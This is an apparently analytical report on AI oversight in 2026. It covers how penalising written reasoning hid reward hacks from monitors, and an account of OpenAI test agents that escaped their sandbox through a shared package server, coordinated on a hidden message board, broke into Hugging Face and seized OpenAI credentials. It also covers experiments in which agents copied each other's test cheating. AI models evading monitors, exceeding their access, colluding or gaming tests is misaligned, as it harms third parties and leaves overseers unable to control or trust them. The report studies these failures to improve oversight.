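A rough calculation shows how much this could mislead a monitor. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% increase applied to the number of hacks, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who only read the reasoning would conclude that hacking had declined slightly, or by more than half if they only counted suspicious words.

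The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so it shows that the mechanism is real but not how often it affects models that people use. Dragan and Popa present the run as a reason for Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

Triggers based on capability can miss changes that make a model harder to monitor. After post-training, Google checks whether a model has gained meaningful new abilities, but a model may become harder to monitor without gaining any. Google's framework lists monitoring of written reasoning as a possible safeguard if the risk from internal use is too high. A penalty applied during training could weaken that safeguard before a later committee relies on it, and the committee would not know about the penalty unless the training team reported it.

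The training team should not be the only reviewer of such a choice, since its main job is to improve the model's scores. The team that runs the monitor should have to approve any change that lets a reward or penalty depend on the written reasoning, because it knows what it needs to see there and would have to work without that information if it disappeared. If the two teams disagree, a body with authority over both stages, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, could decide.

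An approval rule would not have caught this case, though, because nobody intended to penalize the reasoning. The company would also need an automatic test. At regular points in training, it could give the model tasks where hacks are easy to detect from the solution, and compare the number of hacks with the number the model mentioned. If the difference grew, the run would stop until the training and monitoring teams found the cause. Google's figures show that this comparison is possible, at least after the fact.

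The other companies have plans that could include this kind of check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model with rewards and penalties. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the framework. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including training that conflicts with its published principles for its models. This search would find an accidental penalty only if someone had instructed the AI to look for one.

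Some important properties of a model cannot yet be measured when it is released. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which would help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. The benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model. No division of responsibilities would have produced the benchmark, but a committee required to reassess released models could have used it once it became available.

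### What is known about practice

Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own documents. A framework shows what a company has promised, but is only weak evidence of what its staff do. For example, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the rule allowing this doesn't show how often they have done so, or why.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its policy's first year, which it still displays (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted finishing one set of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests also omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which could make a dangerous model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them.

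In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in its policy at the time, but acknowledged that such judgements were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though the policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The pause shows that OpenAI could stop important work, but because it followed a serious incident, it is weak evidence about whether ordinary reviews would have stopped the run.

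Other promises appear incomplete. Anthropic's policy requires a roadmap of safety goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Cheng noted in late 2026 that the published roadmap had no goal for alignment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds the Risk Reports useful for transparency, but points out that they are still largely self-reported.

### Outside assessors with access to the companies

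In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators closer access to their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

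OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Between them, they are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's protocols cover how the parties agree on the scope, settle disputes, interview employees and disclose conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

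These arrangements could reduce the information gap between the companies and the public. An assessor who can question employees may learn whether a rule works in practice, which nobody can learn from the rule's text. But assessors can only report what they find, not stop a training run or a deployment. If a company's leaders disagree with them, the assessors' influence depends on how quickly they can publish and who responds.

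Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. A review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

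Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. This makes good use of specialists, but it could mean that no outsider reads the whole report. Dividing the work by scope, as OpenAI does with its four assessors, carries a similar risk. For example, an assessor who studied only the monitoring system might find that it misses silent cheating, while another who studied only training might see a penalty that seems to be working.

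## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No employee had told them to. The incident involved several kinds of oversight because it began as a test of a model, became a breach of OpenAI's own network and ended as an attack on another company.

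Most of the facts come from two accounts published on August 26. One is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, mostly with the help of AI. The other is OpenAI's own account, in a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

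OpenAI and METR agreed that the outside investigators would study what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. As a result, nearly everything the public knows about decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself.

### From a hacking test to a break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do at their best, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with more safeguards.

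Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They all had access to one internal server that supplied software packages, and on July 8 they began leaving messages for each other there. METR found that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

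The agents also used flaws in the server to reach the internet, where one found working Hugging Face credentials that anyone could have seen. About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. The attacking agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data.

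METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of them already had the hidden code but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

### Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems

The agents also attacked OpenAI's research computers, but METR did not investigate the most serious of these attacks. OpenAI says that, starting on July 9, an agent tried to make the package server deliver altered software to its own test target. OpenAI found no sign that any job had run the altered software. On July 13, agents took administrator control of the server.

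On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control. Agents then gained administrator access to a research computing cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this activity contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it set off the alert that led the company to discover its part in that attack.

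By then, the attack had been over for six days. Hugging Face had announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested both companies were investigating the same incident.

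### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in.

In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. By then, agents in training runs were already using the package server to communicate.

On June 27, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

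On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out the server. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it. The rebuild also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or realize how significant the agents' communication was. It has not explained why they were unaware of this, even though its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

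### Who was responsible for what

OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and operated the computers, so it was responsible as a company for almost everything except the flaws in other companies' software. It is much harder to tell which people or teams inside OpenAI held each responsibility:

| Responsibility | Who held it, as far as the public record shows | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the evaluation | Outside researchers created ExploitGym and OpenAI configured it, but OpenAI names nobody who approved the configuration | Probably impossible tasks, very long attempts and no hacking filters |
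| Isolation of the test environment | OpenAI, which does not name a team | Agents escaped through unknown flaws in a server they all shared |
| Monitoring | OpenAI does not say who chose which work its monitors covered | Monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| Company security | On-call responders in June, and the security team and its leaders in July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart | The tests continued after the June alert and resumed after the July outage |
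| Study of model behaviour | "An internal team" in May. OpenAI does not say which team or whom it told | The July leaders did not know what the agents' communication meant |
| Notice to the victim | OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not say who had the duty to do so | Notice came a week after the attack ended |

The delay in the last row was mostly a failure of detection, since OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert.

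OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, both part of its standing framework, reviewed the investigation and the remedies. OpenAI does not say whether either body had examined the test beforehand or heard about the warnings.

Critics have complained about these omissions. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that the technical report includes no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. The board's report on the Uber crash in Tempe described what each party had done, which nobody outside OpenAI can yet do for this incident. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack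 for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Many news reports said that the agents had "gone rogue". In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026), the researcher Ranjit Singh argues that this phrase makes the agents' autonomy sound like the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that let them escape. Ahmed (2026) similarly writes in Fortune that the models acted beyond limits that "should have been set for them".

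Singh draws on *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report that he and Samir Passi wrote for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh observe that people who give an agent a goal also let it decide how to pursue it, which they call delegated discretion. To supervise such an agent, a person needs to know what it can and can't do, see clearly enough what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to step in before a small deviation becomes a serious failure. Companies often provide only a way to step in, such as a pause button, which is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. That person may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic way to prevent.

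Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents and the organizations that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight. OpenAI both built and deployed its agents. Passi and Singh's report cannot show what went wrong there, because it came out in July and its fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, but its four conditions raise useful questions about June 27. The responders had seen the message board, but they may not have known what hundreds of communicating agents could achieve. It is also unclear whether they could have ordered a stop themselves, because OpenAI says only that they "advised" that there was no need to stop.

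In Singh's view, people at the two companies saw the same activity as different problems. A researcher would see odd behaviour in a transcript, a security tool would register suspicious use of credentials, an engineer would see a failing server, and Hugging Face would see an attack. This resembles General Motors, where one group dealt with stalling and another with airbags. The June alert fits this pattern less well, because the responders saw both the network scanning and the message board and still let the test continue.

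Others defend the word "rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents entered Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that attempts to play down the agents' misalignment miss the point. There is good evidence that they were misaligned. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that some refused while others joined in because they thought it would help their "peers".

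That evidence does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility. Nobody directed the attack, but some of the company's staff had known since May that an agent had gone online without permission. Because it had that warning, OpenAI was responsible for containing its agents, whatever the agents intended.

### What California claims

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

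According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI ignored warning signs and did not monitor its experiments adequately. He also claims that it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

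These are allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI has conceded part of the claim about warning signs by saying that some of them should have led to an earlier response. This doesn't mean it "ignored" them, because a team can investigate a warning, as the June responders did, and misjudge it. The lawsuit treats OpenAI as a single actor, so the state could win without establishing which team was at fault. But the case could reveal internal documents that would help answer that question.

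### Testing three explanations

The break-in alone does not show that OpenAI had organized its oversight badly, because agents can evidently misbehave under various company structures. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reports similar events at Anthropic and Meta. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour by agents across the major AI companies. OpenAI's structure may still have affected how far this attack went and how long it took to discover.

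**Responsibility for the combined risk seems to have been unclear.** The danger came from probably impossible tasks, very persistent agents, a shared server and a lack of monitoring, all acting together. Each may have had a sensible justification, so it matters whether anyone was responsible for considering them together. OpenAI admits that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. It now plans to specify which teams must respond to misalignment and who may make the important decisions, which suggests that this was unclear before.

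OpenAI's plan to clarify responsibilities is weak evidence that nobody held them before the attack. General Motors appointed a head of vehicle safety after its scandal, although it already had a department for suspected safety problems. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the attack and says it will now identify the responsible teams "with more specificity", so some duties had apparently been assigned already. An ownership gap is possible but unproven, because OpenAI has not published the mandates its teams had before the attack.

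**The owners did not share information.** There is better evidence for this. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders in July did not know about it. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The July leaders, at least, had an information gap. A coordination gap may have caused it, but OpenAI does not say whether nobody told them or somebody did and they missed the significance.

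Better communication might not have prevented the attack. The June responders knew about the message board and saw no need to stop the test. The July responders knew that an intruder had taken over the server, and they revoked the agents' credentials, so they must at least have suspected the agents. Yet the tests resumed two days after the responders opened a security incident. The leaders already had a strong reason to wait, and knowing about the message board would have given them another.

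**OpenAI ran these tests with inadequate safeguards, although it had better ones.** The company used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. In retrospective tests, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, as saying that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident.

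OpenAI had a reason to switch off the hacking filters, because they would have kept it from measuring what the models could do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not restrict the agent. The case for using other safeguards during the test is harder to judge. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but they might also have changed the test results.

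The estimate of a day's warning is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI tested its current monitors, which it had made better at recognizing this kind of behaviour after studying the July incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The isolation of the test environment is a more mixed case, because OpenAI could not have known about every flaw in the package server, but after July 5 it knew that agents could do serious damage there.

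Inadequate safeguards are the best-supported explanation, and poor escalation made things worse. But the reason OpenAI left the monitors off could be organizational. OpenAI says it had focused monitoring more on internal coding than on research work. Someone may have knowingly accepted the risk, or everyone may have assumed that the tests were another team's concern. Only the second explanation would point to a problem with how OpenAI divided the work. The most useful evidence would be the June version of the incident response plan, anything the May team reported, and the reasons for restarting the tests on July 7.

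### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its research computers and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also changing who must respond to an alert and what they have to decide:

- Rules based on severity will determine when staff must escalate a concern. Unauthorized coordination between agents is one of the listed triggers.
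- The response plan will specify which teams take part, who can pause or end an activity, who approves a restart, and who arranges notice to affected outsiders.
- The most severe alerts reach responders at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The 30-minute rule could have changed the outcome in June. The on-call staff had found the cause of the alert and decided that the test could continue. Under the new rule, finding the cause would not have been enough, because agents were scanning the network and the alert was not a false positive. However, the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

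Singh would go further on restarts. He recommends that a safety team review the findings of research and security staff before work resumes. The team would have the authority to demand changes or refuse a restart, and the company would record its reasons. He cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems acceptable, and each decision to proceed became a reason for the next. OpenAI's plan covers the power to approve a restart, but the company has not said publicly who will have that power or what evidence that person will need.

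Whoever approves restarts also needs to see the earlier warnings together. All three warnings at OpenAI involved the package server, but the May activity took place in training runs and the June alert came from ExploitGym, so a separate log for each test would not have been enough. If OpenAI had filed the warnings under that server, anyone deciding on July 7 whether to reconnect agents to it could have found the message board, the forbidden internet access and the hostile takeover in the same record.

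## A scoring model for teams that run AI agents

OpenAI began to clarify who must respond to misbehaving agents only after an attack. A company could look for such gaps earlier by listing possible failures and asking who would notice each one, who could stop it and who would be responsible. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, turns these questions into a scoring model. Iyer assigns a set of alarms, powers and responsibilities to each of three imaginary types of team, and the model calculates how well each set would handle each failure. Iyer, an independent researcher, did not observe real teams.

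### Three types of team and six groups of failures

Iyer distinguishes the teams in seven respects, including these five:

| | Ordinary software team | Hybrid team | AI-native team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The same input always gives the same result | Predictable core, with some AI components | Mostly generated by a model |
| Actions | People trigger everything important | AI recommends, and people approve anything irreversible | Agents carry out chains of actions without approval for each |
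| Responsibility for failures | The team that built the feature | Shared among feature, model and data teams | Ambiguous or undefined |
| Alarms | Errors and missed performance targets | The same, plus checks for changes in model behaviour | Require an understanding of what the agent did |
| Changes to the system | Separate releases that engineers can compare line by line | The same, plus model updates | Continuous and sometimes unannounced |

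The model contains 20 failures in six groups. The boundary group has five and the others have three each.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Security | Text from an attacker makes an agent do something unintended |
| Privacy | Personal data goes to an outside model provider |
| Autonomy | Several permitted actions add up to a result nobody wanted |
| Change | A provider updates a model without telling anyone |
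| Ownership | An incident has no accountable owner |
| Boundary | Another team's software treats a model's estimate as a certain fact |

Iyer considers the boundary group new, because existing lists of AI risks look at one system at a time.

### How the scores work

Each team gets three scores for each failure:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No alarm would go off | An alarm would go off indirectly or after the event | A direct alarm exists |
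| Containment | Nobody has the power to limit the damage | Someone can limit it partly or by hand | Someone can stop it directly |
| Escalation | No clear owner | Several teams could work out who the owner is | One clear owner and a defined way to reach them |

The total runs from 0 to 6. Iyer classifies totals of 0 to 2 as low coverage, 3 or 4 as medium, and 5 or 6 as high.

A score of zero for escalation usually means an ownership gap, a zero for containment an authority gap, and a zero for detection an information gap. Coordination gaps have no score of their own, but they cause several of the boundary failures.

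One of these failures starts with a model update that increases the variance of the model's outputs without changing their average. Suppose a model rates refund requests for fraud on a scale from 0 to 1, and another team's payment software rejects everything above 0.8. The ratings of honest requests average 0.5 and roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 14 in every 10,000 honest requests are rejected. If an update doubles the standard deviation to 0.2 but leaves the average at 0.5, that number rises to about 670.

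Iyer scores this kind of failure as follows:

- **Detection: 0.** The model team's alarms go off only when outputs leave their permitted range, and these have not. The receiving team checks that it gets the right type of data, and it does.
- **Containment: 1.** Once somebody finds the cause, the model team can go back to the old version, but only by hand and after the damage has begun.
- **Escalation: 0.** The model team sees nothing wrong, and the receiving team sees strange inputs that it is not responsible for.

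The total score is 1 out of 6 (0 + 1 + 0). Iyer expects teams to take weeks to find the cause, because the problem looks like a bug in the receiving software. Restoring the old model would not help the customers whose refunds the software had already rejected. Iyer lists that as a separate failure, in which nobody is responsible for correcting decisions based on the faulty output.

The score also depends on the receiving team. If its software accounts for uncertainty in its inputs, for example by checking how widely they vary, detection and escalation each rise to 1 and the total rises to 3.

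### Coverage falls as teams adopt agents

| | Ordinary software team | Hybrid team | AI-native team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures scored | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Median score | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Low coverage | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium coverage | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| High coverage | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Four of the five poorly covered failures score 0 for escalation. Iyer then gave the AI-native team owners for the declared behaviour of the tools its agents use, the chains of actions that agents carry out, and the boundary with other teams' software. All five failures moved out of the low band with no new alarms or powers.

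The 15 failures in the last column are apparently those in the first five groups, with the boundary failures scored separately. The model-update example cannot be one of the five poorly covered failures, because Iyer says no team in the main comparison has a score as low as 1. Elsewhere, Iyer counts 15 such failures for a fully AI-native team instead of five. The larger number may include boundary failures, but Iyer does not explain the difference.

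### What the result rests on

Iyer defines AI-native teams as having unclear responsibility for failures, so failures without owners are to be expected in the model's results. Iyer acknowledges this and shows that the main result disappears when the team gets the three owners. When Iyer randomly altered what each failure requires of a team, in 2,000 trials at each of several rates, the weak spots stayed in the same groups in at least 99% of trials. When Iyer altered the teams but kept the three owners missing, that result held in about 89% of trials. The result therefore depends little on the details of the model, but these tests can't establish whether real teams lack those owners.

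The fall in the median also reflects a difference in which failures are counted. The ordinary team is scored on only four, since a team without agents cannot suffer from an agent's mistakes. When Iyer scored every team on every failure, the ordinary team came out worst. Leaving out failures that a team cannot have is reasonable, but it means that part of the decline comes from adding harder failures to the list. Of the groups that apply to all three teams, only ownership gets worse, from medium to low, while coverage of security and privacy stays the same.

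Adding the three scores can also hide a serious weakness. If the model-update example had a clear owner, it would score 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, which counts as medium coverage. But no alarm would go off, so the owner would not know there was a problem. A company using the model should look at the lowest score as well as the total.

To support the assumption about missing owners, Iyer matches each group of failures with a public incident. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system treated people's averaged income as their actual income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, though it used simple arithmetic and no AI model. These cases show that such failures happen, but not who was responsible inside each organization beforehand.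 An airline can be liable to a customer whether or not any employee had the duty to check the chatbot.

Iyer also asked three senior engineering managers whether the team types and failures were recognizable, and they agreed in 90 of 94 ratings. Only one of the managers had a team that shipped autonomous agents. A manager can find a failure plausible without knowing how common it is or whether other companies have made someone responsible for it. The Vista researchers could at least compare their measures with thousands of real failures.

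The model also describes teams that build and run agents, and these teams can usually change or stop their agents. An oversight committee may only give advice, and it often learns about a problem from the people it oversees. The three questions are still useful for a committee, but the scores do not apply to it.

### Do organizations name an owner for each agent?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Ivanti, a company that sells IT and security software. According to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*, 85% of IT professionals said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organization had a named, accountable owner. Only 42% said this accountability held up in practice. Ivanti (2026) surveyed 3,900 employees in six countries, including 1,500 IT professionals.

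The striking difference between the two figures is hard to interpret. An Ivanti summary describes the 42% as those who say accountability is "actually clear", which is different from saying that it works. Ivanti also sells IT management software, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem.

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 228 IT and security professionals who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. Of these, 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% were unsure. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), which names no sponsor for the survey, says in its headline that "at most companies, nobody knows". These figures don't support that, because different companies can give the job to different departments and each be clear about it. The 15%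 who were unsure are better evidence that some companies have nobody responsible, although some of these respondents may just not have known who it was.

The same caution applies to an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, which Gibson (2026) describes in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*. Of these executives, 98% said their organization had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But only 17% named the chief information or technology officer as responsible for harm by agents, and no other role was named more often. The survey also found that 54% govern generative AI tools and agents under separate frameworks, so a chatbot that gains tools would have to move from one framework to the other.

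Other surveys suggest owners often lack the means to do their job. IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, which is an authority gap. The consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and 41% said agents could make or approve important business decisions. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. IBM and EY sell services that would help close these gaps.

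Iyer assumes that organizations lack owners for tools, chains of actions and boundaries between teams. A company could name an owner for every agent and still lack all three, so even if most organizations do name one, that would not by itself show that Iyer's assumption is too pessimistic.

The surveys provide even less information about committees. Ivanti reports that 49% of organizations have an AI oversight body, and 26% of the executives in IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey reported a board-level AI committee. Neither figure indicates whether these bodies prevent failures. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) describes an experiment on governance, but the experiment tested a written procedure added to an agent's instructions. The procedure raised one model's success rate on healthcare approval tasks from 24% to 40% and produced no overall gain for another model.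 This is not evidence about committees, which can question an agent's owner or order a shutdown.

### Failures that no single agent causes

Even an owner for every agent may not be enough when agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describe failures that arise from the interaction between agents:

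| Failure | What happens | Why separate owners could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Agents make the same mistake and take each other's agreement as confirmation | Each agent's answer appears to have been checked |
| Diffuse causation | Many reasonable actions together cause harm | No agent took the decisive step |
| Confused deputy | An agent without permission for an action asks another agent to do it | The second agent acts within its own permissions |
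| Orphaned sub-agents | Someone stops a supervising agent, but the agents it launched keep running | The supervisor's owner believes that the work has stopped |

False consensus is a particular problem if a company uses several agents to check each other, because a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

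A public experiment called AI Village shows how a mistake can spread through shared files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people while helping other agents organize an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The owner of o3 could have been responsible for the invented list and the owner of Claude Sonnet for the empty file, but the days were wasted because of how all the agents treated the file afterwards.

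Reid and colleagues recommend a named owner for each agent, but they also want organizations to test the whole system as they will use it. A company that runs all the agents can do this. When agents from several companies interact, no company can see or stop all of them, so the companies need shared rules, records and tests. On the open internet, there may be nobody with authority over the whole system.

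These failures may still be uncommon. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organizations rarely connected agents on purpose, except for coding. But a company can end up with a multi-agent system without planning one, for example when a customer's agent contacts the company's customer-service agent.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often the failures they describe occur. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured one such failure in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. That total counts an agent once for each round it worked.

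Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited agents from bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

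The following results are all for the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |

The 33% is mostly due to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it for team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 did.

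A committee that tested this model on its own would see little cheating and might reasonably approve it. With no further training, the same model would cheat almost every time in a team whose record contained an accepted cheat. Tests before release should therefore include other agents' work, labeled as it would be in the real system.

Agents kept cheating even though the AI reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, a result that would earn the top score for detection in Iyer's model. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. The rejected code stayed in the record as an example of how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing it would reduce cheating.

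In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and put one agent that always cheated in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Over three rounds, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that difference could come from problems that made cheating more tempting throughout a network. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that agents copied each other.

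Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A monthly committee's warning would come far too late, so the warning would have to come from an automatic check or another agent.

The habit of cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting new tasks with new agents may therefore be an easy precaution.

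The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so a company cannot assume that one developer's models are always safer. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often agents cheat at work.

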